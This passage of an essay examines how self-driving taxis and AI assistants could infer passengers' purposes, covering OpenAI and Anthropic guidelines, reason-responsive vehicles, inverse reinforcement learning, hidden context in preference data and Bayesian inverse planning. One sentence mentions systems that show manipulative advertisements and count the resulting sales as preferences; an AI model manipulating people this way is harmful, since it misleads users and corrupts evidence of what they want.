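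The matching passage in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the assistant to consider the intent and context behind an instruction, not just its wording. The assistant may think broadly about a user's long-term goals, but it must never pursue goals "in ways that aren't directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant can suggest how to approach them, but it must not message the colleague itself. OpenAI has revised the document twice since this October 2025 version. The summaries of those revisions in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to this passage, though both mention small edits elsewhere.

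On ordinary requests, the companies differ mainly in emphasis. Anthropic lists wellbeing as a consideration in its own right. OpenAI relies more on a *scope of autonomy*, an understanding between user and assistant about which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend, and when it must stop and check. The assistant must stay within that scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's best interest, and should ask for approval if it needs a wider scope.

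A passenger who has collapsed can't give approval, so a taxi company that adopted OpenAI's rule would have to include calling for help in the car's scope before the trip began. That seems a good idea anyway, because passengers would know in advance what the car might do. Anthropic's list would let a system take the collapse into account without such an arrangement, but passengers would find it harder to predict what the system would do. Neither company wrote these passages for vehicles, whose mistakes can be harder to correct than an assistant's misreading of a request for a synonym.

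### Vehicles that respond to reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness* (2020), Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio draw on Anscombe and Bratman to order the reasons that ought to affect an automated car by how close each is to the car's behaviour. An intention to brake or overtake is close, a plan to be at the hospital by three is farther away, and values such as road safety are farther still. In their view, people have meaningful control of a car only if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, including some outside the car, such as cyclists and the policymakers who set the traffic rules.

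Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turned this condition into a score for the paths that a car might take. They write each reason as a function that gives the car a value between 0 and 1 at every moment, and average the values over the path. If F is that average for reason b of person i, α is the weight of the reason for that person, and w is the weight of the person, then a path T scores

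S(T) = B(w) × Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_b α_ib F_ib(T)

The factor B(w) is 1 when everyone has equal weight. It falls as the weights become less equal and reaches 0 if anyone has no weight.

The example comes from a real incident in which a Tesla in self-driving mode stayed behind a cyclist on a road where double solid lines forbade overtaking. In the simulated version, the cyclist is riding at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit, and there is no oncoming traffic. Three people each have one reason for how the car should behave. The policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants room and doesn't want a car behind him for long. The car can pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind the cyclist.

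With equal weights, passing with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving the cyclist more weight made passing with the large gap the best option, while staying behind became best when the policymaker had more weight. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change the result, and Suryana and colleagues offer no method for setting the weights.

The functions matter as much as the weights. If distances are in metres and times in seconds, a car one metre over the solid line keeps 82 per cent of the policymaker's value for that moment, and a car one metre too close to the cyclist keeps 82 per cent of the cyclist's value for space. If the car follows the cyclist for five seconds longer than the driver's patience lasts, the driver keeps 37 per cent. This helps explain why a quick, close pass scores well, though a cyclist might well dispute that it serves his reasons.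 Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that some people, such as the police, may see compliance as all or nothing, and they want studies of whether people feel that a car is tracking their reasons.

The balance factor also protects people less than it appears to. It depends only on the weights, so for any set of weights it multiplies all four scores by the same number and can't change which path is chosen. A cyclist with a very small weight still has almost no influence on the result.

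The method could include the purpose of a hospital trip, since each person may have several reasons. In the example, though, the driver's only reason is saving time, which is the same for the son and for a woman having a heart attack. A different purpose could change how readily the car overtakes but not which entrance it heads for, because the method compares short manoeuvres. Ordering reasons from near to distant is still useful to a designer, who can check whether anything in the car responds to the reasons at each distance. For example, a planner that trades comfort against progress responds to near reasons and some traffic rules, but not to a distant reason such as being with one's mother.

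### Several people in one trip

Gabriel's list mostly concerns one person and one system, but a self-driving taxi often has to consider several people. Anthropic distinguishes a system's *principals*, on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it should weigh, from other people whose interests are at stake. When Claude translates for someone, the other person in the conversation isn't a principal, but Claude should still be honest and considerate toward them. In a taxi, the passenger is a principal and a cyclist ahead is not. The cyclist doesn't get to choose the destination, but the car should give the cyclist's interests a lot of weight when deciding how to drive.

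The principal is less clear when one person books the car and another rides in it. Suppose a woman books a taxi to take her elderly father to a clinic, and halfway there he asks to go home. For assistants, OpenAI ranks the developer who sets up a service above the user. Its example is a maths tutor whose developer has told it to give a school pupil hints but not solutions. When the pupil demands the full solution, the tutor should keep giving hints. The pupil wants to finish the exercise, but the tutor's purpose is to teach him algebra.

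A taxi company that copied this ranking, with the account holder in the developer's place, would keep driving a competent adult to an appointment he has refused. Anthropic's version is less strict, since it entitles users to some things that the business deploying Claude cannot override. A similar rule would suit the taxi. As the account holder, the daughter can decide which trips to pay for, so the car needn't take her father to the seaside at her expense. But he decides whether to stay in the car, and it should let him out somewhere safe if he asks.

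The person who booked the ride has a stronger claim when the passenger is a child. If a mother sends her ten-year-old to the hospital to see his grandmother and he asks to go to a friend's house instead, the car should continue to the hospital, because she is responsible for where he goes. But if he says he can't breathe, the car should no longer take him to his grandmother's ward. His mother would be appalled if it kept to her instruction, since getting him help would now serve her purpose better.

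Requests from teenagers are harder to handle. Under the principles OpenAI added in December 2025 for users aged 13 to 17, the assistant should encourage them to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. But a sixteen-year-old riding to a confidential appointment may have a good reason to keep it from the parent whose account she is using. A receipt showing the clinic's address would reveal it even if the car did not otherwise notify anyone. It may also be unclear who is making a request. In OpenAI's example, a question about the tooth fairy may come from a parent with a child listening, and the recommended answer suits either of them.

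A patient's companion raises a different problem, because he may be the only one speaking. Suppose a man asks a self-driving taxi to go to his wife's usual hospital, while she sits beside him with chest pain and a nearer hospital has an emergency department. The purpose of the trip is still her treatment. His request is evidence about what she wants, and may be the best evidence available if she can't speak, but if she can answer, her answer should count for more. He also has his own purpose, which is to stay with her. If an ambulance crew meets the taxi and has no room for him, she no longer needs the taxi, but he still needs to get to whichever hospital the crew chooses.

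Other road users matter most when the passenger's purpose is most urgent. In the method of Suryana and colleagues, a heart attack could justify giving the passenger more weight, and enough weight would make passing close to a cyclist acceptable however the cyclist felt about it. Gabriel mentions an alternative from moral philosophy, in which rights are constraints that no total of benefits can outweigh. The NAVSIM score already treats at-fault collisions much like this, and a driver's role includes a similar standard. Constraints seem right for serious danger to people outside the car but too strict for every traffic rule. Suryana and colleagues give the example of a driver who briefly mounts a kerb to let an emergency vehicle through.

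### Purposes that change on the way

Suppose the hospital ward calls the son during the taxi ride to say that his mother can go home. He set out to visit her, but now he needs a ride home for both of them. The destination he requested is still the hospital, and he may not think to mention the call.

A request can also change while the purpose stays the same. If he asks the car to stop at a chemist, he may be buying something his mother wants. OpenAI's rules for assistants partly cover this. Under them, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal authority if it contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant, for example by changing the context. When this is unclear, the assistant should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, considering cues such as the time between messages. Under that rule, the hospital is still the destination after the stop at the chemist,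 but "take me home" replaces it. The call from the ward is not an instruction to the car, so the rule doesn't apply to it.

OpenAI also requires the original user or developer to approve any change to an agreed scope, which is a sensible protection when an assistant is spending someone's money. Under the same rule, a passenger who falls ill in a self-driving taxi booked by someone else could have to wait for the account holder to approve a new destination.

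Bratman's account suggests how firmly a system should keep to a purpose. People stick to their plans because constantly reconsidering them takes effort, but they do reconsider when something relevant happens. It would be tiresome for a car to ask the son every few minutes whether he was still visiting his mother, but worse for it to ignore the closure of the hospital's entrance or his own sudden shortness of breath.

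If he does become short of breath, he may insist that he is fine and that his mother is waiting. He still wants to visit her, but getting treatment is now a more urgent purpose, which he doesn't yet accept. He can do both at the same hospital, so a driver could offer to stop at the emergency entrance and help him get word to the ward. He would then be close to treatment without having to give up the visit.

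A system can also mistake a change of purpose for an error of its own. If it inferred that the son was only visiting his mother, and he then loads her bags into the car, it may conclude that he had planned to collect her all along. This makes no difference to the drive home, but the next time he asks for the hospital, the system may expect a second passenger when he is only going to visit.

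## Why preference data do not reveal purposes

A taxi company might hope to learn from its trip records what its passengers are trying to do. Suppose the records show that a woman goes to the hospital every Tuesday, always by the bypass. She could be having treatment there or visiting her mother. She would take the bypass either way, so another year of records would not help the company tell which.

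### Many aims fit the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) asked which reward functions would make a person's observed behaviour the best possible, and found that a large set of them would. A reward function that gives every outcome a score of zero always qualifies, because no other behaviour could score higher. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the person's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. An engineer can compute that function efficiently, but it need not match the person's real aim.

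Later work has described the ambiguity more exactly without removing it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still places it at the core of inverse reinforcement learning, and according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), several reward functions typically fit even an infinite amount of data. For a person who usually but not always takes the better option, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the whole set in one formula. Leaving out the time subscripts, it is

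r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ × E[ν(s′)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in situation s, s′ is the situation that follows, E is the average over the situations that might follow, and γ is the weight she gives to later rewards. The function ν gives the value to her of being in each situation. An observer can choose any ν, and for each choice exactly one reward function fits what she does.

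Suppose a woman leaving home takes the bypass to the hospital on 80 per cent of days and the road to the shops on the other 20. If later rewards count in full, the bypass must be better for her by log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. The formula can't separate the value of the drive from the value of being at the hospital, so she may want something there or may just like the bypass.

The same difficulty arises with Tegmark's firefighter, who may have wanted to save the baby or to get warm. A second observation helps only if the two aims would lead her to act differently. If she stays outside a burning warehouse that she knows is empty, wanting to get warm becomes a poor explanation. For the Tuesday passenger, it would be useful to observe a week after her mother has been sent home from the ward.

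Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the whole set of compatible reward functions instead of choosing one. A company using this approach would at least know that treatment and visiting were both still possible. The minimum amount of data needed for this estimate grows with the cube of the number of steps in the task, so doubling the length of the task multiplies it by about eight. More data makes the boundary of the set more precise, but both aims stay inside it however much the company collects.

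### Odd aims and poor planning

So far the observer has assumed that people are good at getting what they want. Suppose a woman with chest pain asks a self-driving car to take her to a hospital's main entrance because she wrongly thinks the emergency department is just behind it. A visitor would have a good reason to make the same request. To tell the two apart from the request alone, the company would need to know whether the passenger was planning well, and it can't judge that without knowing what she was trying to do.

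Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how serious this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour and contains all her skill and all her biases. If π is her policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, then an explanation of her behaviour fits when

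p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because one can always choose a planner that produces her actual behaviour regardless of what she wants. Her behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function unless the observer assumes something about how she plans.

The natural reply is that most of these explanations are absurd and the observer should pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Consider three explanations of a woman who goes to the hospital with chest pain:

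- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces the behaviour we see.
- She wants to perform each action she performs, for its own sake, and does whatever she wants most at that moment.
- She wants to avoid every action she performs, and always does what she wants least.

Each absurd explanation takes only slightly more code than a description of the patient's behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running the explanation has to produce the behaviour. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest. A sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple, which we get by reversing the sign of her reward function and supposing that her planner seeks the lowest score instead of the highest. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish a patient who is trying to get treatment from one who is trying to avoid it and fails every time.

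The result holds even when the observer knows the person's policy completely, and a real taxi company knows much less. It does assume a reasonable programming language, in which steps such as reversing a sign take little code. In a contrived language, the true explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, from informal arguments, that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to include the size of that bias and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed explanation is still about as simple as the true one.

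Armstrong and Mindermann agree that designers can make assumptions to exclude implausible cases, such as a taxi passenger who wants nothing, but they argue that those assumptions cannot come from the behaviour itself. Their poker example shows that even two ordinary aims can be hard to separate. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the odds that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him with a big win, and have judged from his manner that he has the cards. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

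Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats mistakes as random, so it interprets an error that people keep repeating as a preference. If patients often ask for the main entrance by mistake, it will infer that they value the main entrance. The company could even cause the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then treat the resulting sales as evidence of what people like. A taxi app that preselected the main entrance could similarly gather misleading evidence.

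### Data that leave out the occasion

Suppose passengers never make mistakes and the company asks them directly which of two ways of driving they would choose. Their answers will still mislead if the company doesn't record what each trip was for. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the learning system's input *hidden context*. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which is slightly better for most users but much worse for those who need the grant.

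The purpose of a hospital trip can also be hidden context. In the following example, all the numbers are illustrative. Ordinary trips make up 95 per cent of trips to a hospital, and emergencies make up 5 per cent. The car can use a smooth, balanced or fast driving style, and the value of each style depends on the purpose of the trip.

| Driving | Value on an ordinary trip | Value in an emergency | Expected value | Borda count |
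|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 0.80 |
| Balanced | 9 | 600 | 38.55 | 0.50 |
| Fastest | 5 | 1,000 | 54.75 | 0.20 |

The expected value of the fastest drive is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 54.75, and the other two follow in the same way. If the car must drive every passenger identically, the fastest drive is the best choice and the smooth one is the worst.

The last column explains why comparisons give the opposite ranking. The *Borda count*, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that people choose an option over the options on the menu. With n options, it is

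BC(a) = (1/n) × [sum over every option b of P(a over b)]

where an option has a probability of one half against itself. Passengers on ordinary trips choose smooth over both alternatives, so it wins 95 per cent of comparisons with each, and its count is (0.5 + 0.95 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.80. Fastest wins only in emergencies, which gives (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.20. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning, given enough comparisons, always ranks options by their Borda counts. Fitting the usual reward model to these comparisons gives smooth, balanced and fastest scores of about 2.3, 0 and −2.3. A car trained to maximise that score would drive smoothly with a heart attack patient in the back.

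A comparison records only which option won, not how much was at stake. On an ordinary trip the smooth policy beats the balanced one by one point, and in an emergency the fastest policy beats the balanced one by 400, but each counts as one win. In this example, the fastest policy becomes the best single policy once emergencies exceed about 1 per cent of trips, but a ranking based on comparisons would not put it first until they exceeded 50 per cent.

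A better learning algorithm can't solve this with the same data. Suppose the emergency values were 0, 6 and 10 instead of 0, 600 and 1,000. Every passenger would make the same choices, so the records would be identical. But the expected values would now be 9.5 for smooth, 8.85 for balanced and 5.25 for fastest, so smooth would be the best single policy. An algorithm given only the comparisons must produce the same ranking in both cases, and will be wrong in one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no deterministic method can always recover the order of expected values, even from unlimited comparisons of every pair.

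They also found that preference learning still ranks options by expected value if hidden context changes the value of each option independently and in the same random way, and the distribution isn't too unusual. Passengers' moods could meet these conditions, but their purposes don't, because an emergency makes the fast drive more valuable and the smooth one worthless.

The problem also occurs in real training data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful chatbot answer in one half and the more harmless in the other. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, without including which instruction the raters had received. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4 per cent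 of cases, compared with 3.7 per cent for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1 per cent for the model trained on both. On innocent prompts, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful answer at a rate close to chance.

Their method gives each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data affects people's judgements. In one version, the visible features explained 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined, so the method detected the missing instruction without anyone labelling it. In the best version, choosing answers by the bottom of their range cut the rate of harmful answers to 13.4 per cent. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, two percentage points below the standard model.

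A taxi company could use such a method to learn that hospital trips differ in some important way that its records omit, but not that the difference was chest pain. A cautious rule of this kind, applied to the true values in the table, would choose balanced driving, whose worst result is 9. That avoids scoring zero in an emergency, but it scores 400 points less than the fastest drive on every emergency trip. The company would also need those true values, which comparisons don't contain.

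### Preferences with conditions attached

People often say that what they want depends on the occasion. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed a survey in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries described, in their own words, how an AI language model should behave. Answers averaged 40 words. One researcher coded which values each respondent requested or rejected. A language model coded all the answers for comparison, and a second person independently coded a tenth of them. Agreement between the two people was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

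Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached a quarter. Among the 229 people who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57 per cent wanted it, 33 per cent rejected it and the rest had mixed views. Some people distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. One wrote that it "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale quote people who made this distinction but don't count them. The closest figure is the 12 per cent who wanted some kind of customisation, which also includes people who wanted a model fitted to them personally. The survey question invited respondents to describe different behaviour for different contexts, so the answers don't show how often people would mention context unprompted.

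Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that comparisons between two answers can't capture such conditions. This seems too strong when the user states the condition, because preference data for language models normally include the prompt. A reward model can therefore learn to score a human-sounding answer high when the user has asked for one and low otherwise. Conditions that never appear in the prompt are much harder to learn. For example, several respondents wanted answers to suit the user's age, but a child's question may not show that a child is asking.

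The same study contains a small example of users choosing answers that conflicted with their likely purpose. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations from the dataset and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but a reward model trained on them would learn to favour the errors, even if both users had wanted the truth and failed to notice the mistakes.

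### Putting the context back

If missing context causes the trouble, an obvious remedy is to supply it. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide the task into working out the context and then judging the options within it. They show that the error in a system's estimate can't exceed the sum of the errors from these two steps. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two options, let Δ_z be that difference in context z, and let p(z) be the probability of z given the request. With a hat on the system's estimates, their bound is

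|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first sum is the error from misjudging the options when the context is known. The second is the error from misjudging how likely each context is, weighted more heavily in contexts where the choice matters more.

Suppose the taxi company knows all the values in the table but wrongly believes that only 1 per cent of hospital trips are emergencies (again an illustrative figure). The first sum is then zero. When the fastest drive is compared with the smooth one, the second sum is 5 × 0.04 + 1,000 × 0.04 = 40.2. The company thinks the fastest drive is better by 5.05 on average, when it is actually better by 45.25. Almost all the error comes from underestimating how often a trip is an emergency.

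To test the second step, judging answers in a known context, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses which answer is better. In one pair, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better essay covers vitamins and history if it is for a nutrition class, and sales if it is for a business competition. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, wrote the examples, and people agreed with its choices in at least 95 per cent of a small sample.

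Pitis and colleagues designed their test so that models could only guess without the context, and every model they tested without it scored close to chance. When given a description of the situation, models without special training chose correctly in 63 to 81 per cent of cases, and a smaller model that they trained on similar examples reached 96 per cent. This is good evidence that a reward model can learn to use a purpose when it is given one. However, the examples are synthetic, and the contexts were written to settle the choice more clearly than real ones usually do.

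Some models ignored the context even when it was explicit. When instructed to rate poor answers more highly, one version of Llama 3 still favoured the normally better answer in 86.5 per cent of cases on one test, compared with 29.3 per cent for the specially trained model. These models are old, and newer ones may well follow such instructions better. Still, a taxi company would want to check that its planner changes its plan when it receives the word "emergency".

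Another experiment suggests that finding the context is harder than using it. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers, and had GPT-4 guess a context from the prompt and the answers. With this guess, their trained model's agreement with people's choices rose only from 77.2 to 78.1 per cent. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had chosen, agreement rose to 90.9 per cent. This last figure is partly circular, because a context written with knowledge of the choice can reveal it. The first test is closer to what a deployed system would face.

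Context that stays the same is easier to infer. The researchers invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 infer each one from a few of that user's choices. Agreement averaged 52.8 per cent with no profile, 63.7 per cent with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2 per cent with one inferred from 32, and 80.3 per cent with the real profile. A taxi company could learn this way that a passenger dislikes hard braking. But the purpose of a trip can change from day to day, so 32 earlier trips may not help it infer the purpose of today's.

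### What better evidence can repair

According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), combining different kinds of data, or behaviour from several tasks, can remove some of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described. Armstrong and Mindermann write that if people planned perfectly, watching them in every possible environment would leave only differences that don't matter, such as whether all the scores are doubled. A taxi company can't close a hospital to see where its passengers go, but it could ask them where they would want to go if the entrance were shut. Records of real closures, missed appointments and early discharges would also help by making the data more varied.

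Varying the environments helps less with mistakes, since a person who misunderstands hospitals may do so in every environment. The data also need to include the strength of people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if passengers could give each kind of driving an accurate numerical rating, ordinary regression would recover the expected values, and the company would correctly prefer the fastest drive as its single policy. But passengers may find it hard to rate how much a fast drive matters during a heart attack. Even with accurate ratings, the company would still drive everyone the same way. If it knew the purpose of each trip, it could drive smoothly on ordinary trips and fast in emergencies, for an expected value of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5. This is 4.75 more than always driving fast, and the gain goes entirely to the ordinary passengers, who get a smoother ride.

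Shared assumptions can rule out many of the explanations that behaviour leaves open. We know roughly what firefighters do and what people care about, so we don't seriously consider whether the firefighter was cold. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, since they often agree about one another's aims and mistakes. A system can use such assumptions as prior probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir, for example, combine prior knowledge with observed actions to estimate how likely each reward function is.

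This rules out the explanation that the patient secretly wants to avoid treatment and always fails. It does much less to distinguish visiting someone from attending an appointment, since both are normal reasons to go to a hospital. The assumptions also vary between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which people disagreed about which of two choices was rational. A designer who builds in one group's idea of a mistake may misread another group's purposes.

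Language closes more of the gap than either, because a passenger can say why she is travelling. By saying "I'm meeting my mother at the main entrance", she distinguishes her trip from one that would look identical in the records, before the car has chosen a route. If every passenger gave her purpose correctly and the car responded to it, the company would get the full 59.5 in the example. It wouldn't need to estimate a value for every combination of option and context from choices alone, which was the difficulty with treating purposes as context-dependent preferences.

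In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, though, speaking is another kind of behaviour, so the company has to assume that passengers know their own purposes and report them honestly. This is far safer than assuming they always plan well, but the woman who mistakes her heart attack for indigestion will sincerely give the wrong reason, and someone going to a confidential appointment may prefer to give none. Words can also be too vague to settle what someone wants. Among respondents to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's survey who asked for truthful AI, some wanted the consensus of experts and others wanted facts that experts might find unwelcome. Similarly, a passenger who says she is going to the hospital "for my heart" could be going for a routine scan.

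## Inferring the purpose of a trip

A passenger who says she is going to the hospital "for my heart" may be having a heart attack or keeping a routine appointment. A human driver would interpret her words using what he already knows and what he can see. Most people he takes to the hospital are in no danger, but if she is grey in the face and clutching her chest, an emergency is much more likely.

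*Inverse planning* does the same thing with explicit probabilities. It infers a person's goal by asking which goal would make her actions a sensible plan. For a taxi trip, it takes four steps:

1. List the purposes the trip might have.
2. Give each purpose a prior, which is its probability before the passenger has said or done anything.
3. For each purpose, estimate the likelihood of what the system observes, meaning how often passengers with that purpose would say or do the same.
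4. Multiply each prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1.

The last step is Bayes' rule. For a purpose g and an observation o, it is

P(g | o) = P(o | g) × P(g) / [sum over every purpose g′ of P(o | g′) × P(g′)]

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed this as an account of how people work out one another's goals. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) showed how planning software could find the goals that fit a series of actions, though without giving the goals probabilities.

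### The hospital trip in numbers

Suppose a taxi company knows that 5 per cent of the passengers it takes to hospital are having an emergency, 45 per cent have an appointment and 50 per cent are collecting relatives. Of the emergency passengers, 90 per cent ask to go "quickly", compared with 30 per cent of those with appointments and 20 per cent of those collecting relatives. After one passenger says "quickly", the cabin camera picks up what looks like chest pain. The company expects to see that in half of emergencies, 1 per cent of appointment trips and 0.5 per cent of trips to collect relatives. These figures are illustrative.

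| Purpose | Prior | Likelihood of "quickly" | Probability after "quickly" | Likelihood of visible chest pain | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 5% | 0.9 | 16.1% | 0.5 | 92.4% |
| Appointment | 45% | 0.3 | 48.2% | 0.01 | 5.5% |
| Collecting relatives | 50% | 0.2 | 35.7% | 0.005 | 2.1% |

For an emergency, the prior times the likelihood of "quickly" is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The products for the other two purposes are 0.135 and 0.1, so the total is 0.28 and the probability of an emergency given "quickly" is 0.045 / 0.28, or 16.1 per cent. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

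The word "quickly" has a limited effect because appointments are much more common than emergencies. An appointment starts out nine times as probable as an emergency. A passenger is three times as likely to say "quickly" in an emergency, so an appointment is still three times as probable after the passenger says it. Visible chest pain is fifty times as likely in an emergency as on the way to an appointment, which is enough to make an emergency more probable.

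Half of emergency passengers show no visible pain, so its absence is much weaker evidence than its presence. Asking to go "quickly" raises the probability of an emergency from 5 to 16.1 per cent, and if the camera then detects no pain, the probability falls to 8.8 per cent. If the passenger shows chest pain but doesn't ask to hurry, the probability is only 32.7 per cent, because nine in ten emergency passengers do ask.

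These results depend on the priors. If a company wrongly believed that only 1 per cent of hospital trips were emergencies, and kept the other purposes in the same proportions, it would put the probability of an emergency at 3.5 per cent after "quickly" and 70.0 per cent after both observations. It would still consider an emergency the most probable explanation after both observations, but it would be much less sure.

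Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the observations are independent once the purpose is fixed. That assumption can fail if the camera software reports a hand on the chest and a grimace as two signs when both come from the same pain. Counting the chest pain twice would raise the estimate from 92.4 to 99.9 per cent without any new evidence.

### Working out the likelihoods

A company could count how often its passengers say "quickly", but it can't collect statistics on everything a passenger might do. Inverse planning fills the gap by assuming that people act roughly sensibly. Baker and colleagues' model finds the cheapest way to reach each possible goal from wherever the person is. It then assumes that she usually picks the better action, with the probability of an action proportional to

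exp(−β × expected cost of reaching the goal after taking that action)

Here too, a higher β means she makes fewer mistakes. So if an action takes her well out of her way to a particular goal, that goal becomes less probable.

To test whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of "aliens" moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation stopped before the alien arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the wall across the middle had a gap. When an alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, participants gave a lower rating to the goal it could have reached sooner by going through. When the wall had no gap, the same path didn't lower that goal's rating. Ignoring a shortcut is evidence about where someone is going, and a taxi could use similar evidence. For example, a passenger who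 has the car drive past the emergency entrance to reach the main one is less likely to need treatment.

Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model with the participants' ratings. The version in which an alien keeps one goal throughout had a correlation of 0.82 with the ratings. The correlation was 0.93 when the alien could run an errand on the way and 0.97 when it could change its goal. Another 16 participants saw the longer path first and then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. For these judgments, the correlation was 0.95 for the changing-goal version and 0.57 for the fixed-goal version. In a fixed-goal model, every change of direction counts as a mistake by the traveler, so the model would do badly with the son who sets out to visit his mother and learns on the way that he is taking her home.

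However, a much simpler rule, which guesses whichever goal the alien has just moved towards, scored 0.96 in the first experiment. It fell behind mainly in the few cases where the latest moves were ambiguous but the earlier route was not. The correlations also measure agreement with people's guesses, which could be wrong. The participants knew the three possible goals in advance, which a taxi does not.

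Ramírez and Geffner wanted a method that could handle larger problems. They describe the task as planning in reverse, because the observer starts with actions and looks for the goal. Their 2009 method uses planning software to find the best plan for each possible goal, and then the best plan that also includes the observed actions. If the second plan is as good as the first, the goal remains a possibility. In one example, an agent starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it go from A to B and later from F to G. Shortest routes to I and K can include both moves, but no shortest route to C can, so the method rules out C.

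This is too strict for most people, since a single detour can rule out the true goal. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, gave the example of an agent that wanders a little on its way to one of six places. Its path isn't the shortest route to any of them, so the older method would rule out all six. The new version gives each goal a probability. It compares the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O with the cheapest plan that doesn't:

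Δ = cost of reaching g with O − cost of reaching g without O

P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

Suppose a passenger moves her drop-off point from the main entrance to the hospital's east door. If she has an appointment in the east wing, the walk takes two minutes from the east door and ten from the main entrance, so Δ is −8. If she is collecting relatives from the pick-up bay, it takes eight minutes from the east door and two from the main entrance, so Δ is 6. With β at 0.5 per minute, the probability of her choosing the east door is about 98 per cent if she has an appointment and 5 per cent if she is collecting relatives (these figures are also illustrative). To work this out, the company needs a map of the hospital but no records of who has used the east door before.

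Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem, such as guessing which word an agent is spelling with lettered blocks. Given half of the agent's actions and a planner that always finds an optimal plan, the program always included the true goal among those it ranked most likely. With a tenth of the actions, it did so in 75 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the problem. The exact calculation took about 24 minutes for a typical spelling problem with half the actions visible. With a faster planner, the program took under a minute but ranked the right word among the most likely only 54 per cent of the time. Inferring the purpose of a taxi trip would involve fewer possible goals but leave much less time for the calculation.

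### People whose plans fail

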